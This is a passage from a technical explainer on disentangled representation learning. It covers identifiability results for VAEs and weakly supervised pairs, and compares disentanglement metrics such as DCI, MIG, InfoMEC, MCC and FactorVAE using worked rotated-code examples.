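*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to eight data sets and more than 14,000 models and reached the same conclusions. Both versions cover VAE methods from 2018 or earlier that learn from single images. Later work with pairs of images has largely solved the problem of choosing a good run, at least on the same kind of test data.

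### Preferences that break the tie

The best known of the six methods is the β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and co-workers introduced in 2017. It multiplies the VAE's penalty by a number β greater than 1, so storing information in the code adds more to the loss. When the code can hold only a little information, the network should first store whatever reduces the reconstruction error most. A variant called AnnealedVAE starts with a very low capacity and gradually increases it, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time.

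The form of the encoder also makes the VAE objective depend on the choice of axes, because the encoder gives each coordinate its own bell curve and cannot express a correlation between two coordinates for the same image. Suppose an image fixes z₁ to within 0.1 and z₂ to within 0.5. The codes that fit the image form a narrow upright ellipse, which two separate bell curves describe exactly. After a 45-degree rotation the ellipse is tilted, and separate bell curves can only approximate it. For an ordinary VAE with normally distributed codes, the original and rotated decoders fit the images equally well, but even the best approximation lowers the objective for the rotated axes by ½ ln(52²/(100 × 4)) ≈ 0.96 per image, where 100 is 1/0.1², 4 is 1/0.5², and 52 is their average.

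This preference disappears when the image determines both factors equally well, because a circle looks the same however it is rotated. This can happen with an object's horizontal and vertical position. Both preferences also depend on how strongly a factor affects the pixels, which is not necessarily related to whether people have a name for it. A large change in background lighting may get its own coordinate long before a small change in shape.

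Some other methods penalise dependence between coordinates, measured by the total correlation, which is zero only when the coordinates are independent. This penalty alone cannot single out the disentangled code, because the entangled codes in the theorem also have independent coordinates.

Assumptions about cause and effect can narrow the choice further. Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, assume that each factor equals some function of its causes plus independent noise, for example s₂ = h(s₁) + n₂. If the learned coordinates do not mix factors, this assumption determines, up to scale and offset, every factor that has a cause. But it does not rule out mixing, because an encoder can subtract h(s₁) from s₂ and output s₁ and n₂, which are independent and hide the causal link. Ong and colleagues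 accept that unlabelled images cannot exclude such codes. They report that their training tends not to find them on simulated pendulums, water flow and realistic rendered scenes, which is encouraging for those images but does not change the theorem.

### Information about when or where

Extra observations can rule out a rotated code when independence alone cannot. Suppose the two normal factors from the earlier example both have variance 1 in one recording session, but in a second session z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ still has variance 1. The rotated coordinates are independent in the first session, but in the second their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. If we know which session each image came from, we can reject the rotation by requiring independence within both sessions.

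Khemakhem and colleagues turn this into a general guarantee. Their model, the identifiable VAE (iVAE), uses an extra observed variable u, such as a time index or a class label, and assumes that the factors are independent given u. The mapping from factors to data must be invertible, and u must change the factors' distributions in enough different ways. With n factors and k adjustable quantities per factor, such as a mean and a variance, the theorem requires nk + 1 suitable values of u, so five factors with two quantities each would need 11.

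Under some further conditions, the iVAE recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. If the factors are normal, this guarantee requires their variances to change with u as well as their means. When only the means change, the guarantee is weaker, because rotating normal variables with equal variances keeps them independent at every value of u.

In a simulation with five factors and 40 time segments, the iVAE's coordinates reached an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors, while an ordinary VAE and two disentangling variants failed to recover them. The simulated data were generated to meet the theorem's assumptions, but it is much harder to know whether the factors behind a collection of photographs are independent given a time or class label.

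### Pairs that share a known factor

Match pairing needs no such variable, only pairs of images and the knowledge of which factor they share. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what each kind of pair can guarantee. They split disentanglement into two properties, which for colour in the toy world mean:

- **Consistency:** while the colour coordinate stays fixed, changing the other coordinates never changes the object's colour.
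- **Restrictiveness:** changing only the colour coordinate never changes the object's shape or size.

The colour coordinate disentangles colour if it has both properties. Neither property implies the other, and the toy world shows why each kind of pair guarantees only one of them.

Suppose the two images in every training pair share a colour, like a large blue triangle and a small blue circle, while shape and size vary freely. A generator learns to produce such pairs by using the same colour coordinate for both images and drawing the other coordinates afresh for each. If it reproduces the pairs perfectly, its colour coordinate must be consistent, but it need not be restrictive. For example, the code (remainder when shape + colour is divided by 4, size, colour) represents the large blue triangle as (3, 1, 2). Keeping the last number fixed and drawing the others at random gives exactly the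 right pairs. But changing the last number from 2 to 0 changes the shape as well as the colour, turning the large blue triangle into a large red pentagon.

Now suppose the pairs differ only in colour, like a large blue triangle and a large red triangle. Such pairs guarantee restrictiveness but not consistency. The scrambled code (shape, size, remainder of shape + colour) reproduces them, and changing its last number affects only colour. But changing its shape coordinate also changes the colour, since (1, 1, 3) stands for a large blue triangle and (0, 1, 3) for a large yellow circle.

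Shu and colleagues give rules for combining guarantees. Consistency for one set of factors is the same as restrictiveness for all the others. If two sets of factors are each consistent, so is the set of factors they share. If each factor is consistent on its own, the code disentangles them all.

| Training pairs | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Share colour | large blue triangle, small blue circle | colour is consistent |
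| Differ only in colour | large blue triangle, large red triangle | colour is restrictive |
| Both kinds above | both examples | colour is disentangled |
| Some share shape and colour, others share size and colour | large and small blue triangle; large blue triangle and large blue circle | colour is consistent |
| Some share shape, some size, some colour | one set of pairs for each factor | all three factors are disentangled |

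The guarantees allow correlated factors and both discrete and continuous factors, but they require every factor to be recoverable from the image and the learned model to match the distribution of pairs exactly. The rule about common factors also requires enough combinations of factor values to exist. If all triangles were blue and nothing else was blue, no pair could show whether a coordinate stood for "triangle" or "blue".

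Shu and colleagues tested the theory with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Models trained with pairs for every factor had consistently high disentanglement scores across five data sets. In 864 models trained to satisfy only one property for one factor, consistency and restrictiveness were still strongly correlated. The pairs did not guarantee this correlation, so it must come from the networks' inductive biases. It may explain why earlier researchers believed that pairs sharing a factor were enough to disentangle it. The swapping network of Stammer and colleagues also learns from match pairs, so the same distinction applies to it.

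The two properties have a practical advantage, which is that pairs suffice to measure them. Consistency for colour, for example, has the score

1 − (mean squared difference in the colour coordinate between objects of the same colour) / (the same difference between random objects).

A perfectly consistent coordinate scores 1. The last coordinate of the scrambled code scores 0, because two blue objects of random shape differ in that coordinate as much as any two objects do. Researchers can use these scores to choose between training runs without labelling the factors.

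### Pairs that differ in a few unknown factors

Between two neighbouring frames of a video of a robot arm, some joints move and others don't, but there may be no record of which. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs can determine the factors up to reordering and a change of scale for each one. Their theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that a smooth invertible process produces the images, and that the number of changed factors is known and the same for every pair. For each factor, there must also be some chance of drawing two pairs in which only that factor stays the same in both. In the toy world, a pair that shares shape and colour and another that shares size and colour would meet this condition for colour.

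The practical method, Ada-GVAE, drops the assumption that the number of changes is known. It encodes each image as a bell curve in each coordinate and measures the distance between the two images' curves. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest distances. If the distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1, the threshold is 2.1, so the method treats the first two coordinates as shared and replaces both images' curves there with their average. The decoder must then reconstruct both images from the altered codes.

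Averaging penalises mixed codes. If only z₁ differs between the two images, the change appears in both coordinates of a rotated code, and averaging either one destroys part of it. In the original coordinates, averaging z₂ loses nothing, because z₂ is the same in both images. But the method averages only coordinates whose distance falls below the threshold. If the distances are all equal, as they can be for a 45-degree rotation, the method averages nothing, so the mixed code is not penalised.

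In tests by Locatello and colleagues on five data sets, including photographs of a real robot arm, 6,000 models trained on pairs nevertheless clearly outperformed 9,000 trained on single images. Ada-GVAE did better when fewer factors changed within a pair. The researchers could pick out good runs without labels by looking for low reconstruction error on the pairs, and the selected models remained competitive even with single-image models chosen using full labels. Ada-GVAE codes also reduced the number of examples needed for a visual reasoning task, but only when examples were scarce.

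More information about the pairs did not always help, as an older method that relies on knowing which factor changed got worse when other factors had changed too. The researchers also built the pairs by resampling the values of known factors, so the changes were more controlled than they would be in video. If a robot's lamp and background always changed together, the pairs would give Ada-GVAE no basis for separating them. People don't have to name the factors, but how they collect the pairs still determines which factors the method can find.

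### Concepts with separate values

Concepts such as red and triangle have no density, so the theorem about unlabelled data does not cover them directly, but the toy world shows that the problem can be just as bad. There are 32! ways (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) to assign the 32 possible codes to the 32 objects. If all objects are equally common, every assignment has independent coordinates. Only 2 × 4! × 2! × 4! = 2,304 of them keep the factors separate. These assignments rename the values of each factor and may also swap the positions of shape and colour.

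Independence can identify discrete factors when their values have unequal frequencies. Suppose objects are large or small and, independently, blue or red, with 60 per cent large and 70 per cent blue. Large blue, large red, small blue and small red objects then make up 42, 18, 28 and 12 per cent of the data. Two coordinates with two values each are independent only if the two diagonals of their 2 × 2 table have equal products. The true arrangement meets this condition, since 42 × 12 = 18 × 28. The other possible arrangements do not, because 42 × 18 differs from 28 × 12 and 42 × 28 differs from 18 × 12. Independence therefore identifies size and colour, up to their order and the names of their values, which it can never do for two continuous factors.

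The example needs exact frequencies, independent factors and a network that already recognises the four kinds of object. If half the objects were large, the tie would return. Still, the example gives a reason to ask whether discretisation, which replaces a continuous code with the index of the nearest prototype, could itself favour separate concepts.

Proofs that assume continuous variables do not automatically extend to discrete ones. Khemakhem and colleagues first claimed that their guarantee covered discrete observations, then found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, although their simulations suggest that recovery is possible in that case. The theorem behind Ada-GVAE assumes continuous factors, but the method was tested on data with discrete factors. The match-pairing guarantees of Shu and colleagues do cover discrete factors, so they are more relevant to concepts like blue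 and triangle.

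## How disentanglement is scored

Most comparisons between trained models use scores that relate a code to the true factors. To compute one, a researcher runs the encoder on test inputs with known factor values and summarises the relation in a number, usually between 0 and 1. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) divides the common scores into two groups. Some start with a table that relates every coordinate of the code to every factor, and reduce it to one number. Others use interventions, in which a researcher sets a factor and records how the code changes.

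It helps to run all of them on the same small example. Suppose three factors z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the encoder outputs

c₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, c₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2 and c₃ = z₃.

The first two coordinates hold the first two factors rotated by 45 degrees, as in the previous section, which loses no information. The third factor has its own coordinate.

### Predicting the factors from the code

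The framework of Eastwood and Williams goes by the initials of its three scores, DCI: disentanglement (modularity in the terms used here), completeness (compactness) and informativeness. Joshi and colleagues set out the calculation in a form that anyone with labelled data can follow:

1. Set aside part of the labelled examples for testing. Joshi and colleagues keep a fifth.
2. For each factor, train a probe that predicts it from the whole code. The probe can be a linear regression or a collection of decision trees.
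3. Record how much each coordinate contributes to each prediction, for example the size of its weight in a regression or the share of tree splits that use it. Call the importance of coordinate i for factor j r_ij.
4. Turn each coordinate's importances into shares that add up to 1: p_ij = r_ij / (r_i1 + … + r_id), where d is the number of factors.
5. Compute the entropy of the shares, H_i = −Σ_j p_ij ln p_ij. It is 0 if the coordinate matters for only one factor, and ln d if it matters equally for all of them.
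6. The coordinate's score is D_i = 1 − H_i / ln d. The overall score D is the average of the D_i, weighted by each coordinate's total importance.

Completeness, C, is calculated by applying the same steps to the columns of the table. For factor j, the shares are how its importance is divided among the m coordinates, and C_j = 1 − H_j / ln m. Informativeness, I, is the average of 1 − L_j over all factors, where L_j is the probe's error on the test examples, scaled so that a useless probe has an error of 1. For a regression probe, 1 − L_j can be R², the fraction of a factor's variance that the prediction explains.

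In the example, c₁ and c₂ each account for half the variance of z₁, and likewise for z₂. The importance matrix is therefore:

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entropy of the first row is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and the largest possible entropy for three factors is ln 3 ≈ 1.099. So D₁ = 1 − 0.693/1.099 ≈ 0.37. The second row gives the same value and the third gives 1. Every row adds up to 1, so the weights are equal and D = (0.37 + 0.37 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.58. The columns contain the same numbers as the rows, so C is also 0.58. Informativeness is 1, because a linear probe recovers every factor exactly.

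These values depend on the measure of importance. The regression weights that recover z₁ and z₂ have absolute value 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, not 0.5. Using them as importances gives the two mixed coordinates more weight in the average and lowers D to 0.53 for the same code.

With the weighting in step 6, a spare coordinate full of noise hardly affects D, since no probe relies on it. A factor missing from the code also barely affects D, so reports of D should always include I.

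A powerful probe can undo complicated mixtures, so I can be high even when the factors are hard to recover. *DCI-ES* (2022) adds an explicitness score to the framework to measure this difficulty. For each factor, one trains probes of increasing capacity and plots their test error against capacity to get a loss-capacity curve. Informativeness uses only the lowest error on the curve, while explicitness uses the area between the curve and a horizontal line at that error. A small area means even weak probes do nearly as well as the best one.

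Suppose capacity is the number of coordinates a linear probe may use, from one to three, and error is the share of variance left unexplained. In a code that lists the three factors separately, one coordinate predicts z₁ perfectly, so the area under the error curve is 0. In the rotated code, the best single coordinate leaves half the variance unexplained and two coordinates leave none. The curve falls from 0.5 to 0 and then stays flat, forming a triangle of area 0.25. If the weakest probe were instead a linear regression on all the coordinates, both codes would have area 0, so whether the score penalizes a rotation depends on the choice of probes.

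### Measuring shared information

The mutual information between a factor z and a coordinate c measures how much knowing c reduces the uncertainty about z. It is defined as I(z; c) = H(z) − H(z | c), where H(z) is the entropy of z and H(z | c) is the entropy that remains once c is known. It is 0 when the two are independent. Unlike a correlation, it detects relations of any shape, and it stays the same if c is replaced by its cube.

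Ricky Chen and co-workers used this quantity to define the mutual information gap (MIG) in 2018. One divides the mutual information between each factor and each coordinate by the factor's entropy, which gives a value between 0 and 1. The factor's gap is the largest of these values minus the second largest, and MIG is the average gap over all factors. A large gap means that one coordinate is much more informative about the factor than any other, so MIG measures compactness.

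In the rotated code, c₁ and c₂ are equally informative about z₁, so the gap for z₁ is 0. The same holds for z₂. The third coordinate is a copy of z₃ and the other two are independent of it, so the gap for z₃ is 1 − 0 = 1. MIG is therefore (0 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.33.

Taking the last gap as 1 assumes that the continuous values are sorted into bins, because the mutual information between a continuous variable and itself is infinite. The bins also affect the other entries. If the factors are normally distributed, c₁ carries −½ ln(1 − ½) ≈ 0.35 nats of information about z₁. With ten equally common bins, z₁ has entropy ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so the normalised value is at most 0.15. With twenty bins, it is at most 0.12. The gap here stays at 0 because the two coordinates tie, but without a tie the choice of bins would change the score.

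Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, found this sensitivity severe. They proposed InfoMEC, a set of three scores for modularity, explicitness and compactness. If both the factor and the coordinate are discrete, they estimate mutual information by counting how often each combination of values occurs. If either is continuous, they estimate it without bins, using the distance from each data point to its third-nearest neighbour. They also drop coordinates that barely vary.

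Let N_ij be the mutual information between factor i and coordinate j, divided by the entropy of factor i. For each coordinate, InfoM takes the ratio of the largest N_ij to the sum of N_ij over all factors. It averages the ratios and rescales the result so that the lowest possible value becomes 0:

InfoM = (average ratio − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d), where d is the number of factors.

InfoC does the same for each factor across the coordinates, with the number of coordinates in place of d. Hsu and colleagues prefer the ratio to a gap because a gap depends only on the two highest values. A coordinate with values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 for three factors has the same gap as one with 0.6, 0.3 and 0, but its ratio is 0.5 rather than 0.67.

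In the rotated code, each mixed coordinate has a ratio of 0.5 and the third has a ratio of 1. The average is 0.67, so InfoM = (0.67 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.5. InfoC is also 0.5.

Mutual information does not depend on how hard the information is to extract, so explicitness needs a separate calculation. InfoE is the relative reduction in error when the best linear model predicts a factor from the whole code instead of from a constant alone. For a continuous factor this equals R², and for a categorical factor it is the relative drop in the error of a logistic regression. The rotated code scores 1 because a linear model can undo the rotation.

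InfoMEC also avoids a practical problem with tree-based DCI, whose results depend strongly on settings such as tree depth. The two frameworks still ranked the models of Hsu and colleagues similarly, with rank correlations (1 means identical order) of 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness.

### Pairing coordinates with factors

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) follows the definition of disentanglement as recovery of the true factors. If a code recovers them up to reordering and rescaling, somebody can pair each factor with one coordinate so that every pair is perfectly correlated. The calculation looks for the best such pairing:

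1. Compute the correlation between every factor and every coordinate, and drop the signs.
2. Among all the ways of giving each factor a coordinate of its own, find the one with the largest total correlation. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, does this without trying every pairing.
3. Divide the total by the number of factors.

In the example, z₁ and z₂ each have an absolute correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with both c₁ and c₂, and z₃ has a correlation of 1 with c₃. Either way of pairing z₁ and z₂ with c₁ and c₂ gives the same total, so MCC = (0.71 + 0.71 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.80.

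The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures only linear relations. If the factors are normally distributed and a code lists their cubes, each coordinate determines its factor exactly, but the correlation is only 3/√15 ≈ 0.77. This code doesn't mix the factors, yet it would get a lower MCC than the rotated code. The Spearman version correlates ranks instead of values, and gives the cubed code 1 and the rotated code 0.79. The version used should match the theorem being tested, since some theorems guarantee recovery only up to a nonlinear function of each factor.

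Other theorems guarantee recovery only up to an affine transformation, which allows mixing. Researchers then usually report R² from a linear regression on the whole code, averaged over the factors. The rotated code has an R² of 1 but an MCC of 0.80, so MCC would be the wrong test of such a theorem. MCC can also be higher than R². Joshi and colleagues work through a code in which the first two coordinates both equal z₁ + z₂, which makes it impossible to recover z₁ or z₂. If the factors are independent, its MCC is still 0.80, because z₁ and z₂ each have a correlation of 0.71 with the sum, but its average R² is only 0.67.

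MCC is the usual choice in work on identifiability. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 used MCC, nine used R², two used DCI and none used MIG. Several gave no standard score.

### Why the same code gets 0.33, 0.58 and 0.80

All three scores include a 1 for the third factor, so they differ only because of the two mixed coordinates. Each mixed factor contributes 0 to MIG, because its best and second-best coordinates tie. Each mixed coordinate contributes 0.37 to D, because it depends equally on two factors but not on the third. Each mixed factor contributes 0.71 to MCC, because a mixed coordinate explains half of the factor's variance, and the correlation is the square root of that share.

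So the order of the three numbers does not show which method detected more mixing. A D of 0.58 and an MCC of 0.80 can describe the same code, so one cannot compare a D from one paper with an MCC from another. The scales also respond differently to slight mixing. If the rotation is 10 degrees instead of 45, MCC rises to 0.99 but D only to 0.92.

The scores also depend on the number of factors. Suppose we add seven more factors, each with a coordinate to itself, for a total of ten. The first two factors are as badly mixed as before, but D and MCC both rise to 0.94 and MIG rises to 0.80. An average over factors can be high even when two of them are inseparable, so the importance matrix itself is worth reading.

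### Holding a factor fixed

Irina Higgins and co-workers introduced an interventional score together with the β-VAE. To compute it, one picks a factor at random and draws many pairs of images that share its value but are otherwise random. One then averages the absolute difference in each coordinate of their codes over all pairs. A coordinate that carries the shared factor should show a small difference. After repeating this for many batches, one trains a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from the averaged differences. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new batches.

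Hyunjik Kim and Andriy Mnih replaced the trained classifier by a simpler rule in 2018, in what is now known as the FactorVAE score:

1. Choose a factor and a value for it, and draw a batch of images with that value and random values of the other factors.
2. Encode the images, and divide each coordinate by its spread over the whole data set.
3. Note which coordinate varies least in the batch.
4. After many batches, assign each coordinate to the factor that was most often fixed when that coordinate varied least.
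5. The score is the share of batches for which this assignment names the right factor.

In the rotated code, fixing z₃ reduces the variance of c₃ to 0, so the rule is always right for the third factor. Fixing either z₁ or z₂ halves the variance of both c₁ and c₂. Either coordinate is then equally likely to vary least, so the rule is right half the time. The FactorVAE score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. The β-VAE score is also 0.67, because sharing z₁ and sharing z₂ produce the same pattern of differences. A code with no information would score about 0.33 on either metric, the accuracy of guessing among three factors.

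These scores are low only because of the exact tie. After a rotation of 40 degrees instead of 45, fixing z₁ leaves 41 per cent of the variance in one coordinate and 59 per cent in the other. With large enough batches, the rule always distinguishes z₁ from z₂, and both scores rise to 1, while D is only 0.59. Both scores test whether a person could work out which factor was fixed, so a fairly mixed code can score well.

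The interventional robustness score (IRS) of Suter and colleagues is stricter. It puts a number on their interventional test. For a coordinate Z that is meant to carry the factor Gᵢ, the largest shift that the other factors G_J can cause at one value gᵢ is

shift(gᵢ) = max over g_J of | E[Z | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ)] − E[Z | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ, G_J = g_J)] |.

IRS averages this shift over the values of gᵢ, divides the average by the largest shift possible when no factor is fixed, and subtracts the result from 1. A coordinate that never moves therefore scores 1.

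The maximum requires factors with a limited range, so we assume each factor in the example is −1 or 1 with equal probability, which also gives a variance of 1. Fixing z₁ at 1 gives c₁ an average of 0.71. Setting z₂ as well changes that average to 1.41 or 0, a shift of 0.71 in either case. With no factors fixed, c₁ averages 0 and the largest shift is 1.41, so the IRS of c₁ is 1 − 0.71/1.41 = 0.5. The second coordinate also scores 0.5 and the third scores 1, which gives an unweighted average of 0.67. This matches the FactorVAE score only by coincidence. After a rotation of 40 degrees, the IRS hardly changes.

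### One factor over two coordinates

The rotated code is neither modular nor compact, so we can't use it to tell which of the two a score measures. If we instead replace z₁ with the direction θ that an object faces, with all directions equally common, we can use the code (sin θ, cos θ, z₂, z₃). This code is modular but not fully compact, because it spreads θ over two coordinates.

D is 1 because no row of the importance matrix has more than one entry above zero. If the probe for θ relies equally on its two coordinates, the shares for θ are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). With four coordinates in the code, the completeness of θ is 1 − ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5, and averaging over the three factors gives C = (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.83. InfoM is 1 and InfoC is 0.78. The sine and cosine are equally informative about θ, so the gap for θ is 0 and MIG falls to 0.67. MIG measures only compactness, so it penalises this code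 as it would penalise mixing.

MCC can pair the direction θ with only one of its two coordinates, its sine or its cosine. When θ is measured from −180 to 180 degrees, its correlation is 0.78 with its sine and 0 with its cosine, so MCC is 0.93. A linear regression on both coordinates predicts θ no better than the sine alone, with an R² of 0.61, so InfoE is 0.87. If the data contained a limited set of directions and the researcher treated them as categories, logistic regression could separate them all and InfoE would be 1.

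| Score | Three separate factors | Two factors rotated by 45 degrees | Direction as sine and cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| I (tree probe, ideal case) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MIG | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| InfoM | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| InfoE | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| InfoC | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| MCC (Pearson) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| FactorVAE score | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| IRS | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

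The opposite case is a code that packs two factors into one coordinate. In the world of 32 toy objects, one coordinate could number the 16 combinations of shape and colour, and another could give the size. Each factor then has a single coordinate that determines it, so MIG, C and InfoC are all 1. But D is only 0.58 and InfoM 0.63 because the first coordinate carries both shape and colour, so a high MIG does not show that each coordinate carries only one factor.

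Trained models often resemble the sine and cosine case, because researchers usually give them more coordinates than there are factors. Hsu and colleagues used twice as many, and one of their models reached an InfoM of 0.99 with an InfoC of only 0.53. They point out that a code with more active coordinates than factors cannot score perfectly on both. They rank modularity first, explicitness second and compactness a distant third. That order makes sense for someone who wants to read or edit a code, because spreading one factor over two coordinates is only inconvenient, while putting two factors in one coordinate makes it impossible to change either alone.

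### What each score requires

The table below lists what each score measures and how the code can differ from the factors while still getting a perfect score. "Elementwise" means any invertible function applied to each factor separately.

| Score | Property | Differences that do not count | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | modularity | elementwise with a nonlinear probe; several coordinates per factor | all factors |
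| C | compactness | elementwise with a nonlinear probe | all factors |
| I, R² and InfoE | recovery by a chosen probe | affine, if the probe is linear | all factors |
| Explicitness in *DCI-ES* | how much capacity recovery takes | depends on the series of probes | all factors |
| MIG, InfoC | compactness | elementwise | all factors |
| InfoM | modularity | elementwise; several coordinates per factor | all factors |
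| MCC, Pearson | one coordinate per factor | reordering and rescaling | all factors |
| MCC, Spearman | one coordinate per factor | elementwise | all factors |
| β-VAE and FactorVAE scores | whether a fixed factor can be named | no standard class; some mixing passes | groups of images that share a known factor |
| IRS | modularity in the worst case | elementwise; several coordinates per factor | all factors, in all combinations |

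The metrics also differ in how many labelled examples they need. In Joshi and colleagues' tests with five factors, MCC became stable with about 100 examples in most settings, while D, R² and the scores based on mutual information needed about 500.

### Scoring without true labels

Almost every score in the table requires known factor values, which real-world recordings rarely include. Researchers can use Shu and colleagues' consistency and restrictiveness scores if they have pairs of inputs that share a known factor. If they don't have such pairs, they can use a model to label the data.

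Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, did this as part of a benchmark for sequential data, meaning video, audio and measurements over time. For the videos they used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model receives many pairs of samples and describes how they differ, for example that one person has blue hair and the other red. A language model groups similar descriptions into factors, and the researchers drop factors that rarely vary.
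2. For each factor, the model proposes a short list of possible values.
3. For each sample and factor, the model picks a value from the list, as in a multiple-choice test.

Researchers can then compute DCI as usual. They can also use the same model to judge edited videos, which lets them intervene on the code instead of the world. In the benchmark's multi-factor swap, they keep the coordinates for one factor, such as hair colour, randomly change all the others, and decode the result. The judge model should still predict the original hair colour every time, but should predict the original values of the other factors no better than chance. The score averages how well the result meets these two criteria.

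Swapping hair colour requires knowing which coordinates represent it. Barami and colleagues find them automatically, either by training a probe for each factor and taking the coordinates it relies on most, or by swapping sets of coordinates and checking which factor changes. On one published model, automatic assignment raised the swap score from 0.69 to 0.70, and a related score based on newly sampled values from 0.67 to 0.71. Because the network was the same, these small gains show that such scores depend partly on how well coordinates are matched to factors.

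To check the labels, the researchers annotated 100 clips of talking faces themselves. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs for sex in every clip, for glasses in 99 per cent and for background colour in 92 per cent. Agreement was 84 per cent for hair colour, 72 per cent for lighting, 65 per cent for age group and 63 per cent for shirt colour. Barami and colleagues attribute the low figures for lighting and shirt colour to visual ambiguity, which also affects people. The model found six of the eleven factors by itself, and the researchers added the other five, including age group and glasses.

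They then tested whether the model's labels produce the same ranking of methods as true labels. They ranked six methods by the average of the swap score and the three DCI scores on two artificial video data sets: Sprites, which shows animated characters, and 3D Shapes, which shows coloured objects in a room. Barami and colleagues describe the agreement as almost perfect. Their published scores, averaged in this way, give the same order on Sprites. On 3D Shapes the rank correlation is about 0.83 because one method moves from fifth place to third, but the best and worst methods stay the same.

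The scores themselves agree much less. The best method has modularity scores of 0.89 on Sprites and 0.92 on 3D Shapes with true labels, but 0.43 and 0.49 with labels from GPT-4o. Some drop is expected, because wrong labels make a factor harder to predict from any code. Model-made labels are therefore more useful for choosing between methods than for deciding whether a given code is disentangled. Even the evidence for the rankings comes from only six methods, tested on simple rendered scenes with clear-cut factors. There was no comparable test on the talking faces, because the benchmark's best method produced blurred faces and its swaps failed to keep the background separate.

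## What a high score does not show

Even when the labels are right, a metric may give a high score to a code that mixes its factors. If the score is accurate, people may still be unable to use the code to change one factor at a time.

### How far the metrics agree

Different metrics ranked the same models differently. In their study of VAE methods, Locatello and colleagues found that the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores agreed well, as did MIG and D, but Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score did not follow the others. According to Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), the remaining metrics agreed strongly on three versions of the simple flat shapes but only mildly on other data. Two models that looked about equally disentangled to the eye had D scores of 0.77 and 0.94.

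MIG and D agree, but they aren't interchangeable, because MIG measures compactness and D measures modularity. The rotated code from the previous section suggests why they agree. Mixing two factors across two coordinates damages both properties, so the two scores will rank models similarly when the models often mix factors this way.

Marc-André Carbonneau and co-workers reviewed the metrics in *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020). Their controlled tests showed that the metrics differ in what they measure, according to *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024). That paper adds that the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores penalise mixing only weakly, which fits the perfect score they give to a 40-degree rotation.

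### Codes built to test the metrics

When a trained model gets a surprising score, either the model or the metric could be at fault. Joshi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by not training any encoders. They drew factor values at random and computed the code from them with a formula they chose, for example by rescaling each factor or by mixing them all with a matrix. Because they knew how each code related to its factors, they could attribute any wrong score to the metric. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 samples.

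They proposed four properties that a metric should have:

1. Correlations between the factors do not change the score of a fixed encoder.
2. A code scores 1 if it captures everything that can vary freely, and less if it misses something.
3. Extra coordinates that add no information about the factors do not change the score.
4. A code made of random numbers scores about 0.

None of the metrics had all four.

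### Correlated factors

Suppose three factors each have variance 1. The first two, z₁ and z₂, have correlation ρ, and z₃ is independent of both. The code is

c₁ = z₁ + 0.8z₂, c₂ = 0.8z₁ + z₂ and c₃ = z₃.

For codes of this form, with any weight ε between 0 and 1 in place of 0.8, Joshi and colleagues derive

MCC = ⅓ (1 + 2(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)).

With a weight of 0.8, MCC is 0.85 when the factors are uncorrelated, 0.93 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.99 at ρ = 0.9. The encoder mixes the factors in the same way each time, but the score rises because z₁ and z₂ become nearly equal, so z₁ + 0.8z₂ is close to 1.8z₁, which correlates almost perfectly with z₁. As the correlation becomes more negative, the score first falls, to 0.73 at ρ = −0.8, and then rises towards 1. In experiments with random mixing matrices, MCC for a mixed code reached 0.97.

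The paper states this result for linear mixtures in general, but it has exceptions. In the 45-degree rotation, the second coordinate contains only the difference z₂ − z₁, which correlates less with either factor as the factors become more correlated with each other. The MCC of that code falls from 0.80 to 0.67 as ρ approaches 1, so correlated data can raise or lower MCC, depending on the mixture.

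If two factors are almost always equal, a mixture of them is a good substitute for either on typical inputs, which is one possible defense of the high scores. But the mixture fails on the rare input where the factors differ, and for anyone who wants to change one factor and leave the other alone.

D has the opposite weakness. With ten factors, it fell close to zero after even moderate mixing, so a code that kept all the information scored much like noise. Even for a code that listed at least five factors separately, without mixing them, MIG dropped from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose to 0.99.

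R² hardly changed with correlation, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. But a linearly mixed code can score as high as a separated one, so a high R² shows only that the factors can be recovered linearly from the code.

### Missing factors and extra coordinates

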